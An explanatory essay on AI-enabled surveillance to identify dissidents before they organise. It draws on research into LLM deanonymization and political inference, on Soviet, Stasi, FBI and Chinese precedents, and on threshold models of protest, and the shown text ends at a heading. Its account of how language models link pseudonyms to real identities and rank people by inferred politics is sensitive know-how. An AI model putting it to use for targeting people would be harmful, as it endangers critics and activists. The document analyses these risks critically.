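# AI-enabled political surveillance and the targeting of dissidents before they organise

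## What it means to identify dissent before it organises

Political surveillance is a state's monitoring of people for what they think or say about how it governs them, and for what they might do about it. The aim is often preventive. Officials want to find likely opponents before they form a party, set up a strike committee or hold a march. Police forces did this with informers and card files long before computers. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, matter here because they can sort large amounts of ordinary writing by meaning, which until recently took a human reader.

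Tomas, an invented example, repairs buses in a provincial town under an authoritarian government and posts on a local forum under a nickname. In January he complains about the price of cooking oil. In March the heating fails at his daughter's school, and he posts photographs of children in coats. By summer he is naming the district official who gave the repair contract to a cousin. In October he jokes about the governor's new car, and in December he writes that nobody in the government building will ever answer for anything. He has not joined any group or called for any action. A few people who write like this end up leading a protest, but nearly all the others carry on with their ordinary lives.

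### The chain from text to intervention

To target Tomas, the state has to collect his posts, link his nickname to his real name (identity linkage), estimate his political views (political inference), and work out how fast and in what direction those views are changing (his opinion trajectory). It then has to rank him against everyone else who complains, and act against him. Each step adds its own kind of error, which later steps rarely correct.

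The main problem with collection is missing data. People who fear the police write less, or write in code. The Hong Kong activist and former legislator Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, reports that scholars call this the "authoritarian data problem", meaning that the harder a state represses speech, the less dissenting text it has for training its systems. The record therefore over-represents people who are less careful about what they write. A committed opponent may post only about football, while Tomas, who would not call himself an opponent, leaves a year of evidence.

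Where the law makes people register accounts under their real names, linking an account to a person takes almost no effort. Elsewhere an investigator has to work from clues in the writing, and AI agents can now do some of that work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the direct identifiers and had an agent search the web for each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for 86. Those users had never tried to hide, so most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. A wrong match is hard to catch later, because the posts in the file really are critical, and even careful reading won't show that somebody else wrote them.

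The next step is to infer the author's politics, and some of the evidence is in text that is not political. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, guess whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats from their comments on general topics. The model scored 0.61 on single batches of comments, where random guessing would score about 0.5, and 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses for each user. Sorting Americans into two parties is easier, though, than telling whether a man who is angry about a cold classroom is angry at the headteacher, the district or the regime.

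Models also infer too much from too little. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025) lists among their common failures constructing a whole opinion from a few cues and missing sarcasm, so they can misread a joke about a governor's car. Allusion is even harder for them. In *ParsHate* (2026), a test set of hateful posts in Persian, a model tuned for the task scored 2 out of 100 on veiled posts that relied on historical or cultural references, which made up 48% of the veiled posts. Hate speech is not dissent, but people writing under censorship rely on the same sort of reference.

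Reading a trend in someone's posts requires distinguishing a change of opinion from a change of mood. *LiFT* (2026), which concerns how models follow one author over time, defines a stance as a position on a specific claim, "not tone, emotion, or level of detail". By that definition, Tomas's stance may not have changed since March; he may only be angrier. *D-MODD* (2026) traced individual users through French posts about climate change and found that they tended to drift towards one of two stable positions and fluctuate randomly around it, so a few months of movement can be random. Everyone's vocabulary also changes over time, so a classifier that suits one year's language may misread the next year's. *Mapping the Winds of Stance Dynamics using Potential Landscape Models* (2026) raises this risk, although a hand-checked sample in the same study showed no steady decline in performance.

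Ranking puts people in order of priority, usually with a score. Somebody has to decide what raises that score, and anger is far easier to count than the ability to organise, so the loudest complainer can outrank a quiet person whom the neighbours would follow. Scores can also look more reliable than they are. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested a commercial model that attaches a confidence figure to every answer. On one task, judging empathy in peer-support conversations, the model gave at least 90% confidence on 78% of the items and got 62% of those wrong.

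The intervention might be a warning from a local policeman, a travel ban, a conversation with Tomas's employer, or detention. Officials are then treating a probability as a fact about a person. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), interventions under China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police data system, reportedly sometimes rested on uncertain probabilistic results. Officials also lose the chance to learn from a mistake, because if Tomas gets a warning and never protests, they can count the warning as a success whether or not he would have protested without it.

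### Measuring the errors

Researchers describe these errors with four terms. Precision is the share of flagged people whom the system flagged correctly. The agent in the Hacker News test put forward 251 names, of which 226 were right, so its precision was 90%. Recall is the share of the people sought whom the system finds, which in that test was 226 out of 338, or 67%. The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait. If 50 adults among 100,000 would ever help to organise a protest, the base rate is 0.05%. The decision threshold is the score above which a system treats somebody as a risk. If a police force visits everyone scoring over 80, lowering the threshold to 60 would find more organisers, but police would also visit more people who would never organise a protest.

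The base rate misleads people most often. Every account in the Hacker News test had a real owner for the agent to find. Lermen and colleagues point out that when true matches are very rare, any guess is probably false. Future organisers are rare enough that false matches would dominate any forecast of who will act.

How much a false positive matters depends on who is using the system. A police force that has to justify itself to a court needs high precision, but a government that sees no harm to itself in a mistaken travel ban can set a low threshold and accept the errors. Inaccuracy alone therefore does not protect Tomas.

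### What changed when machines could read

Older monitoring software matched keywords, and somebody then had to read the results. A search for "protest" or "resign" misses Tomas, who never used either word, and a search for "school" returns posts from parents across the province. A language model applies a plain-language question to the whole text. It can often identify "that building" as the district office, handle slang and several languages, and summarise a year of posts in a paragraph.

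Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, tested seven models on posts from a political forum and found that they also detected stance better when given a summary of the user's earlier posts. Summaries of well-chosen political posts worked better than summaries of larger random selections. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at UC Berkeley, told TechCrunch after examining a leaked dataset that the older system relied on human labour for keyword filtering and manual review, and that a language model would make control of information more efficient and finer-grained.

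Analysts' reading time used to limit surveillance, even in rich states with legal access to the material. The Intercept (2016) published a secret 2009 British study of PRESTON, a programme that intercepted the communications of people ministers had named on warrants. PRESTON collected more than 5 million items in six months, and the authorities had not viewed 97% of them.

In 2013, Chinese state media reported that the country employed more than two million internet opinion analysts, according to the BBC's *China employs two million microblog monitors state media say*. The most popular microblogging site then carried 100 million messages a day, or about 50 per analyst, which one person could easily read. But the one analyst the article describes spent the day searching for keywords supplied by clients and compiling reports on negative comments about those clients. Following each author for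 a year would have been a different and much bigger job.

A rough calculation shows how AI changes the scale of surveillance. Suppose a million people each write 1,000 posts in a year. At ten seconds a post, reading them all would take about 1,500 full-time staff that year. In September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki measured prices of roughly $0.03 to $7.90 per 1,000 items for commercially hosted models, so processing the same billion posts would cost roughly $27,000 to $7.9 million. The cheapest of those models scored only 63 out of 100 at sorting single passages by political ideology, where guessing scores 33 and the best model scored 65. On whole documents, the cheapest scored 65 and the best 83.

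The advantage of AI in identity linkage is also its lower cost. The Hacker News agent used clues that a skilled investigator would also have spotted, at $1 to $4 a profile. Some state offices are already making similar savings. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit that shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. However, Law notes that human reviewers still make the final judgements in Chinese censorship, and that it remains unclear whether AI has much reduced total spending on stability maintenance, the party-state's term for preventing and suppressing unrest. Agencies may simply read more material as reading becomes cheaper.

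### Prevention, reaction and neighbouring practices

Preventive repression is state action against people for what officials expect them to do, before any protest or organisation exists. Reactive repression punishes dissent that people have already expressed or organised. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction, between repression before a protest and repression once one has begun, and uses Zimbabwe as an example. In March 2011 the authorities saw signs that the opposition was planning a march, so they sent out riot police and arrested organisers, and no march took place. In August 2018, after a disputed election, soldiers fired on crowds. The United States expressed concern about the 2011 arrests and imposed sanctions over the 2018 shootings. In global data for 2010 to 2019, the same researchers found that only visible repression,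 like the 2018 shootings, predicted new sanctions. This gives governments that worry about foreign opinion a reason to act before protests begin.

Even the 2011 arrests came fairly late, since the opposition already had organisers to arrest. Early identification means singling out likely dissidents before they organise, which allows a government to act sooner, against somebody like Tomas.

Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, argue that authoritarian leaders keep power primarily through prevention, and targeted prevention depends on knowing whom to target. Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl (2024), in *Preventing Dissent*, call identifying potential opposition a key challenge for any dictator. Fear leads citizens to publicly express views they do not privately hold, which is known as preference falsification. Secret police exist in large part to find out what citizens privately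 think, and in data on 111 non-democratic countries between 1962 and 2010, having secret police was associated with less protest.

A regime can also prevent protest without identifying anyone, by closing a square or cutting off communications. The Journal of Politics blog's *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression* observes that autocrats routinely repress in ways that look arbitrary, even though this risks popular outrage. Good identification is attractive partly because it could let a government act against the few people it fears and leave most others alone.

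Censorship, propaganda and face recognition share tools with early identification but are used for different purposes. Censorship removes a post, and the authorities may never contact its author. Propaganda tries to influence the audience. Face recognition at a demonstration identifies people who have already turned up, so it serves reactive repression. An official could use a classifier built for deleting posts to rank their authors, but evidence that a state censors with AI does not prove that it also ranks people with it.

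### Catastrophic risk and the available evidence

Losing his job or spending a month in detention would be a grave wrong to Tomas, but a harm is catastrophic only if it is very large in scale or lasts a very long time. Early identification of dissidents could reach that level if a state applied it to a whole population. It could also do so if it kept opposition from ever forming and so contributed to lock-in, a political order so durable that later generations cannot realistically change it. It is debatable whether using AI to read people's communications at low cost makes either outcome much more likely.

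Successful prevention leaves little evidence, so researchers study it in several ways. Historians use the archives of fallen regimes to check whether states managed to identify dissidents early without AI, and how many staff and informers they needed. Theorists examine when removing a few individuals would stop a movement, given certain assumptions about fear and coordination. Controlled tests measure how well models infer people's views or link their accounts when the researchers already know the answers. Forecasting trials address a harder question, whether anyone can predict who will act or when.

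Evidence of what states do comes from leaks, company reports and public records. Leaked files, such as those of Geedge Networks, a Chinese seller of internet-filtering systems, can show what officials bought and what vendors promised, but seldom how well the systems worked. AI companies' misuse reports cover only the state users each company caught on its own service, so they cannot cover anyone who runs a downloaded open-weight model without the developer's oversight. In democracies, contracts show what agencies buy, and court cases show where judges stop them. Researchers can use surveys, browsing records and protest counts to test for a chilling effect, in which people say, read or do less because they believe someone is watching. However, the most frightened people are the least likely to answer a survey.

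## Historical precedents: files, informers and lists

The Soviet political police began keeping files on potential enemies soon after the 1917 revolution, and twenty years later the state used such files to help decide whom to shoot. Historians have traced similar lists in East Germany, the United States and China, from the first suspicions to the actions officials eventually took.

### The Soviet card indexes

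Many Soviet offices kept such files. In *Nicolas Werth, L'ivrogne et la marchande de fleurs*, a review of Werth's history of the Great Terror of 1937–38, Graziosi (2008) lists among them the political police, the Communist Party's control commission, local councils, employment bureaus and the ordinary police. By 1937 they were watching about 15 categories of people, much the same as in 1922, including priests, former members of rival socialist parties, veterans of peasant uprisings and people with contacts abroad. The most important new group was the "kulaks", supposedly rich peasants whom the state had deported in the early 1930s. Nobody knows the total, but Graziosi puts it at well over a million. A card usually recorded what somebody had once been, which was easy to find out and impossible to change.

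In 1933 the Soviet government introduced internal passports to keep unwanted people out of the main cities, which gave the police a new way to collect names. According to *Social disorder, mass repression, and the NKVD during the 1930s* (Shearer, 2001), every precinct was supposed to keep a card index of passport holders, and its officer was supposed to gather information from doormen, waiters, shopkeepers and shoe-shine men. Before handing out passports, the police drew up lists of undesirables, mainly from informers' reports. Three-man boards called troikas then sentenced people without a court. In the last five months of 1933, the boards in the Russian republic heard 24,369 cases and released nearly 17,000 people, so by the police's own standards about 30% of these arrests were correct.

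The categories also grew. In the 1920s a "socially dangerous element" was somebody with a criminal record. An order of May 1935 extended a similar label to professional beggars, people with no fixed job who knew criminals, and children over twelve caught committing a crime. The police had detained nearly 266,000 people under it by the end of that year. The chief prosecutor, Andrei Vyshinskii, wrote that the boards would take cases "for which there is no foundation for transfer to a court".

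Shearer links these sweeps to a shortage of staff. In the early 1930s nearly a third of the country's regions had only one political police officer. Local forces could not keep their passport indexes up to date, so they periodically cleared out the markets, railway stations and flophouses instead. In early 1937 Nikolai Ezhov, head of the NKVD, which ran both the ordinary and the political police, told the party's Central Committee that this was the wrong way to find enemies. He complained that 80% of the offences for which the security branch made arrests had nothing to do with its work, and that it had neglected the agents and investigations needed to expose people who pretended to be loyal. Yet five months later he ordered the largest sweep of all because, according to Shearer, the leadership now expected war and feared that Germany and Japan would organise former kulaks and other outcasts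 into an uprising behind the lines.

### Order 00447

On 2 July 1937 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, told regional chiefs to register the kulaks and criminals who had returned home from exile or prison. The chiefs had five days to report how many they proposed to shoot and how many to send to camps. The Hoover Institution's *The Great Terror*, a chapter from Marc Jansen and Nikita Petrov's biography of Ezhov, records that Nikita Khrushchev, then the party leader in Moscow, reported 41,305 people, 8,500 of them for shooting. Ezhov and his deputy adjusted the regional figures and sent them back as quotas. NKVD Order 00447, which Ezhov signed on 30 July, provided for 268,950 arrests and 75,950 executions, and allowed regions to apply for more.

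Provincial officials applied for higher quotas almost at once. Omsk province started with a quota of 1,000 executions, and by 10 December its board had condemned 11,050 people to death. By November 1938 the boards had sentenced 767,397 people under the order, 386,798 of them to death, about five times the number originally planned. Shearer gives slightly lower totals of nearly 766,000 and nearly 385,000. The NKVD condemned another 247,157 people to death in separate operations, without quotas, against Poles, Germans and other nationalities. Graziosi puts executions for the whole terror at between 725,000 and 741,000 in less than 16 months, or about one adult citizen in 200.

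Historians disagree about how far the card indexes determined who became a victim. Paul Hagenloh argues that files from the passport campaigns made the terror easier to carry out. Rittersporn (2009), in *Paul Hagenloh, Stalin's Police*, finds this too simple. The terror reached far beyond the cities where the passport system mattered most, and people convicted of breaking residence rules made up only about 2% of prisoners in the early 1930s. The order also covered many groups that the regions had not counted in July. Moscow did not turn to the Mensheviks, a rival socialist party that the Bolsheviks had suppressed in the early 1920s, until February 1938.

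Rittersporn is probably right that there was no master list, but having a card on file still greatly affected a person's chances of arrest. The police arrested around 10% of adult men among the deported kulaks and, according to Graziosi, about 90% of former Mensheviks. In January 1938 Stalin himself wrote to Ezhov asking whether the NKVD had an index of former members of the Socialist Revolutionaries, another defeated party, who were serving in the army, and said he wanted it quickly.

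The NKVD ran out of names in its files before it had filled its quotas. In Sverdlovsk it then divided its investigators by talent. Those it called "intellectuals" wrote conspiracies and confessions from a template, and the "breakers" forced prisoners to sign them. Ezhov had told regional chiefs in advance that "a certain number of innocent people will be annihilated too". He had set the threshold for treating someone as an enemy so low that it hardly mattered how many of those selected were guilty.

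The terror did destroy groups that might have organised opposition. Graziosi reports that about 90% of the clergy perished, and suggests that Stalin may have stopped because he had got what he wanted. The terror was much less successful at finding traitors. Genrikh Liushkov, the NKVD chief who ran the deportation of more than 170,000 Koreans from the Far East because they might help Japan, defected to the Japanese in 1938. The killing did not produce an orderly society either. *Policing Stalin's Socialism*, a Times Higher Education review of a later book by Shearer, notes that police reports from the late 1930s show as much social disorder as those from before the purge.

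### The KGB's warning talks

By the end of the 1950s the political police, now called the KGB, had adopted a far milder form of prevention, which officers called *profilaktika*, a word borrowed from medicine. Nazrullaeva and Harrison (2024), in *If You Do Not Change Your Behavior*, studied it using 359 KGB documents from Soviet Lithuania, which cover 790 people warned in the late 1950s and the 1970s. A case typically began when an informer, a telephone tap or an opened letter drew attention to somebody who had told a subversive joke, repeated news from foreign radio or said too much when drunk. The KGB watched the person for a while, then invited them in for a conversation. There was no violence. The officer wanted the person to admit a mistake and promise to correct it, and both knew the KGB could speak to an employer, a landlord or a university, or take the matter to court. Surveillance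 could continue for months or years afterwards.

Harrison's earlier paper on the same practice, *If You Do Not Change Your Behaviour*, explains the reasoning behind it. The KGB regarded petty deviation as a first step towards a serious state crime and as a bad example to others. An official would apply similar reasoning to Tomas and his joke about the governor's car.

Most of the people warned were young Lithuanian men from ordinary backgrounds. Only a minority had been in prison or exile, and their share fell between the two periods, while party members were over-represented in both. An index of former landlords and partisans would therefore not have included most of the people warned. The KGB found them because somebody heard what they said, so it depended on informers.

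In October 1975 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told the party leadership that warnings worked. By his figures, the KGB had warned 121,406 people between 1967 and 1974, and only 150 of them, about one in 800, had later stood trial for a state crime. Prosecutions for state crimes had fallen from 5,413 in 1959–62 to 2,423 in 1971–74.

Nazrullaeva and Harrison consider this a creditable performance, even after making a large allowance for biased reporting and for offenders the KGB missed. But Andropov had nothing to compare it with. If only one in 800 people who tell subversive jokes would ever go on to commit a state crime, the KGB would have got the same result by leaving them all alone. The fall in prosecutions is also hard to interpret. Most of it had happened by 1966. The KGB was already giving warnings by then, but prosecutors may simply have become more careful after a 1958 Supreme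 Court review found that too many political cases lacked evidence of intent.

The main effect may have been on people the KGB never met. By the 1970s its reports described remarks as "unhealthy" and focused less on re-educating the speaker than on protecting whoever might be listening. The KGB directly warned only about 120 in every million Lithuanians each year, but many more would have noticed when a colleague stopped complaining.

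The KGB warned people in Lithuania at about twice the average Soviet rate, but this did not prevent riots in Kaunas and other Lithuanian towns in May 1972, after a young man named Romas Kalanta set himself on fire in protest. The KGB responded with more warnings, giving them to 525 people in Lithuania in 1974 compared with 282 in 1971. Under Mikhail Gorbachev the number of warnings fell to a few hundred a year across the Soviet Union, and Lithuanians soon built a mass independence movement. The KGB had kept most of them quiet for thirty years, apparently without changing what they thought.

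### The Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, responded to a shortage of watchers by hiring more staff. In October 1989 it had 91,015 full-time employees, or one for every 180 inhabitants. Most estimates put the number of its informers between 170,000 and 190,000. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argues that the number was nearer 110,000, because the higher figures include people who did little more than lend the Stasi a flat for meetings.

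Stasi officers could open an "operational check on a person" (*operative Personenkontrolle*) because of a suspected offence, a "hostile-negative" attitude or merely a sensitive job. The case officer wrote down the reasons and a plan, got a superior to approve them, and collected reports from informers, workplaces and neighbours, and sometimes opened post. At the end the officer wrote a closing report. If the check had not supported the suspicion, the Stasi archived the file but kept the person's card in the central index. In other cases it warned the person or tried to recruit them as an informer. If the check had strengthened the suspicion, it opened an "operational case" (*operativer Vorgang*), which could lead to prosecution.

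The Stasi also used *Zersetzung*, which means decomposition or corrosion. By the 1970s East Germany wanted international recognition, and political trials were embarrassing. Stasi Directive 1/76, of January 1976, therefore set out ways to wear opponents down without arresting them. Officers were to ruin a person's reputation with a mixture of true and false stories, arrange failures at work to undermine their confidence, and make members of a group suspect one another. The plan for two Berlin dissidents, Gerd and Ulrike Poppe, included measures to break up their marriage. Victims often could not tell whether anyone was behind their troubles. This took a lot of staff time, because an officer had to know a person's life in detail before working out how to damage it.

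The Stasi also kept lists of people for use in an emergency. By December 1988, about 86,000 people were on these lists, of whom the Stasi planned to arrest nearly 3,000 and intern nearly 11,000.

The Stasi knew its organised opponents very well. In a report of 1 June 1989, it counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, 600 of them in leading positions and 60 in a hard core. Several leaders of the parties that formed that autumn were Stasi informers, including Ibrahim Böhme of the new Social Democrats and Wolfgang Schnur of Democratic Awakening. On 31 August the minister, Erich Mielke, asked his district commanders whether an uprising like that of June 1953 was about to break out. The commander from Gera told him that it wasn't, and that the Stasi's job was to prevent one. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in protest.

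The regime fell even though the Stasi had identified the organisers correctly. Nearly all of the marchers came from outside the groups that the Stasi had counted. Many had spent the summer watching friends and colleagues leave through Hungary, which had opened its border with Austria, and files on pastors and peace activists could not have shown how these marchers would react. The Stasi's information was also of little use without a decision to act on it. Moscow would not send troops to save the government, and the leadership in Berlin gave no clear order to shoot, so the emergency lists were not used.

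### The FBI's indexes and COINTELPRO

Democracies have kept such lists too. In 1939, as war began in Europe, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover had his agents start a Custodial Detention list of people to arrest in an emergency. The evidence included informers' reports, membership of German or communist associations, and subscriptions to suspect newspapers. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the bureau arrested several thousand German, Italian and Japanese nationals with the help of its lists.

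In July 1943 the attorney general, Francis Biddle, ordered Hoover to stop using the list. Biddle had found no legal authority for it, and thought that judging how dangerous somebody was without regard to time and circumstances was "impractical, unwise, and dangerous". Hoover renamed it the Security Index and told his agents to keep its existence confidential. In 1950 Congress passed an emergency detention law with narrower criteria than the bureau's, but the Justice Department privately told the FBI to keep using its own. The index held about 26,000 names at its height in the mid-1950s. When Congress repealed the detention law in 1971, the bureau kept many of the names in a new Administrative Index.

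The government never carried out the mass round-up for which Hoover had built the Security Index, but from 1956 the FBI acted against many of the same people through COINTELPRO, short for counterintelligence program. It first set out to disrupt the Communist Party, and later added the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black organisations and the student left. Agents wrote anonymous letters to spouses and employers and spread false rumours that members were informers, much as the Stasi did after 1976. In the most openly preventive document, a memorandum of March 1968, the FBI instructed field offices to "prevent the rise of a 'messiah'" who could unify Black nationalists. It already had candidates for that role in mind, including Martin Luther King.

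Burglars took files from a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent them to newspapers, and the bureau closed its COINTELPRO programme that April. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church, examined the records in 1975 and 1976 and found that FBI headquarters had approved 2,370 COINTELPRO actions and held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The FBI had investigated the NAACP, the country's main Black civil rights organisation, for about 25 years to see whether communists controlled it, although an early report had already said that the organisation was trying to keep away from communists.

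The committee also asked whether any of this had worked. Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI carried out more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives, but the government prosecuted nobody in that period under the laws against planning or advocating its overthrow. Congress's auditors examined the investigations of individuals in 1974 and estimated that 1.3% had led to a conviction. The bureau had learned of any activity in advance, legal or illegal, in only about 2%. Neither the FBI nor the KGB left a comparable group of suspects alone, so there is no way to test the defence, which Andropov also used, that disruption made prosecution unnecessary. The FBI was often late as well. It opened its programme against the student left in May 1968, after students had already occupied buildings at Columbia University.

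### China's key persons

Mao Zedong's government labelled its presumed enemies as landlords, rich peasants, counter-revolutionaries or "bad elements", originally to redistribute land and keep watch on people. More than 20 million people carried one of these labels in the three decades after 1949, and their children suffered for it as well. During the Cultural Revolution, local militias used the labels to choose whom to kill. In Dao County, in Hunan province, they killed more than 4,000 people in 1967, most of them from labelled families. The government did not begin removing the labels in large numbers until 1979.

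China's police ran a surveillance programme for what they called the "key population", which dates from the 1950s. The political scientist Minxin Pei reconstructed it from local police records and yearbooks in *The Sentinel State* (2024). Police stations kept a file on each listed person in their area. The list covered people suspected of political offences, recently released prisoners and people whose private quarrels might turn violent. A looser list of "key individuals" included persistent petitioners, members of banned religious groups, discontented army veterans and activists. The local officer visited them and asked neighbours or employers to report on them. Before party congresses and sensitive anniversaries, the police might stand guard outside somebody's home or take them out of town until the event had passed.

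Pei argues that this system depended much more on the Communist Party's organisation than on technology, and that it was working long before the police had cameras or databases like the one they later used in Xinjiang. He estimates that the specialised political police have no more than about 100,000 officers, roughly one for every 14,000 people. The party supplements them with ordinary police, neighbourhood committees, universities, state companies and informers. Informers make up around 1% of the population by his estimate, and many of them report little of use.

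The lists were weakest against people who did not fit an existing category. On 25 April 1999 about 10,000 followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement based on breathing exercises, surprised the government by gathering outside the leadership's compound in Beijing. Many were pensioners and some were party members. The government banned the movement that July, and its followers became a standard category of key person.

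### Labour, and the movements that never formed

In all four countries, it took little effort to put a name on a list. The evidence might be a party card from 1917, a newspaper subscription or one overheard joke. Checking whether the suspicion was justified took far more work, and all these agencies were short of people to do it. The NKVD mostly skipped this check. The KGB kept to a small number of cases, and the Stasi hired on a scale that few countries could afford. China's police passed much of the work to neighbours and employers. Even if a language model did the reading, somebody would still have to visit people at home or watch their homes from outside.

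The lists also tended to grow, probably largely because of the incentives of the people who kept them. An officer could expect blame for leaving out someone who later caused trouble, but faced no penalty for adding an unnecessary name. The old names were then available to later officials, whatever their plans. The clerks who filed cards on defeated socialists in 1922 could not have known what Ezhov would want them for, and the 1935 definition of a harmful element was in force two years before anyone proposed to shoot people in that category.

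Archives cannot show which movements would have formed without the secret police. If a KGB warning in 1970 stopped a young man from organising a strike five years later, his file would look just like that of a man who was never going to organise anything. Economists can estimate part of the effect by comparing districts of East Germany or Poland that had more secret police with those that had fewer, but they cannot identify the particular movements that were prevented.

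The surviving records are also a biased sample. Stasi officers shredded and tore up files in the last weeks of 1989, and the KGB's central archive in Moscow is still closed, which is why much of what is known about its warnings comes from Lithuania. The secret files that researchers can read come mostly from governments that fell or had to answer to a legislature. If a state has identified dissidents so early that it has never faced a serious challenge, its files are probably still secret.

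## Theory: when early identification stops a movement and when it does not

Another way to study movements that never formed is to start with assumptions about how people decide to protest and work out what happens when the authorities remove someone beforehand.

### Thresholds

Joining a protest is safer when many others have already joined, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter built a model on this idea, in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person will join. This is unrelated to the decision threshold of a scoring system. Somebody with a threshold of 0 will start alone, while somebody with a threshold of 80 will wait for 80 others. Granovetter mostly writes about riots, but he meant the model to also cover strikes,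 voting and walking out of a boring lecture.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts shouting, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting. Let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. If n people are protesting now, F(n) people will be protesting a moment later, and the protest stops growing when F(n) = n.

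If the police detain the person with threshold 1 the night before, the person with threshold 0 still protests, but everyone else needs to see at least two people protesting and sees only one. As a result, one person protests instead of 100. Granovetter made the same point by replacing the person with threshold 1 with someone with threshold 2. He suggested that newspapers would report a riot by radicals in the original crowd and a lone troublemaker in the altered one, although 99 of the 100 people were the same.

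Detaining anyone in this crowd stops the protest from growing once it reaches that person's threshold. Without the person whose threshold is 60, for example, 60 people protest. If the police picked somebody at random, about 50 people would protest on average. If they knew whom to detain, they could reduce that to one or none.

The same detention does not stop the protest from spreading in a crowd that has two people at each threshold from 0 to 49. Two people start. The police have detained one of the people with threshold 1, but three others have thresholds of 1 or 2, so five people are soon protesting. Five become 11, then 23, 47 and 95, until all 99 who are still free have joined. No single detention can stop this crowd, and two can do so only if the police detain both people with threshold 0. A randomly chosen pair has a 1 in 4,950 chance of being those two.

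The value of early identification depends on how people's thresholds for joining a protest are distributed, not just on the average. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before they will. Granovetter modelled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the spread. About six people rioted when the standard deviation was just below 12.2, and nearly all did when it was just above. It would be hard to tell these two crowds apart with an ordinary opinion survey.

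An official who read Tomas's posts would learn that he was angry, but Tomas's threshold also depends on how much he fears arrest, whether he could afford to lose his job and who would look after his daughter. As Granovetter notes, two people with the same threshold may have different politics. The person with threshold 1 could be a mild critic with little to lose, so even inferring everyone's politics perfectly would not be enough to find that person.

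Chance also affects whether a riot starts. Granovetter considers a city in which 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and random crowds of 100 gather from time to time. About half of these crowds produce no rioters or only one, because either nobody has a threshold of 0%, or one person does and nobody has a threshold of 1%. If the police had arrested somebody the day before, they would naturally credit the arrest for the calm. They would also have to prevent a riot at every gathering. If each gathering has an independent 10% chance of turning into a large riot, a city with ten gatherings has only a 35% chance of staying quiet.

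One arrest stops 99 people partly because the model is so simple. When Granovetter's collaborators ran simulations in which people were influenced more by friends than by strangers, the protest of 100 usually shrank to one person without any arrest. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes cascades less sensitive to gaps in the thresholds. For instance, somebody who normally waits for two companions might join one on impulse, and the chain would continue. A government that relied on one well-chosen arrest would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

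### Hidden opposition and sudden revolutions

Nobody can observe a person's threshold until that person acts on it, and in a repressive country many people also hide their opinions. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used preference falsification to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. In his model, each person has a private preference between the government and the opposition, which a secret ballot would reveal, and chooses which side to support in public. The rewards for publicly supporting a side grow with its size, but a person who hides a real preference loses some self-respect.

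In Kuran's model, a person sides with the opposition when A(S) + H(x) is greater than B(1 − S) + H(1 − x). Here x is the person's private support for the opposition, from 0 to 1, and S is the share of the public they expect to back it. A and B are the social rewards of supporting the opposition and the government, and H is the satisfaction of being honest. People who dislike the government more switch when they expect a smaller opposition, so Kuran in effect explains where thresholds come from.

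This makes it hard to tell whether a calm country is close to mass protest. In Granovetter's altered crowd of 100, one person has threshold 0, two have threshold 2 and nobody has threshold 1, so only one person protests, year after year. If a cold winter then lowers one person's threshold from 2 to 1, all 100 will join. Nobody would have predicted this, perhaps not even the person whose threshold fell.

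Kuran's best example is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left the country, the CIA concluded in a study that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still trying to find him another place of exile, as his permission to stay in France was due to run out the following April.

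In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the same theory to Eastern Europe in 1989. He argued that by hiding their dislike of communist rule, people had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, a book about East Germany, emphasises that no group organised the Leipzig gathering of 9 October. The Stasi could probably have detained every leader on its lists without preventing the gathering.

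In Kuran's account, early identification looks more useful when a regime survives because each opponent feels alone, since removing the few people who would speak first helps to preserve that feeling. Kuran also thinks that revolutionary leaders are unusually good at detecting a regime's weakness and exposing it to others, so detaining one of them could matter much more than detaining someone else with the same threshold. But everyone else's hostility remains, and the next shock may affect somebody the police have never noticed.

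The theory is hard to refute because hidden opposition can explain both a long calm and a sudden collapse. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses a computer simulation of the theory to study what makes such collapses more or less likely. A simulation can show whether the theory is coherent, but not how much hidden opposition a real country has.

### Prevention as a contest

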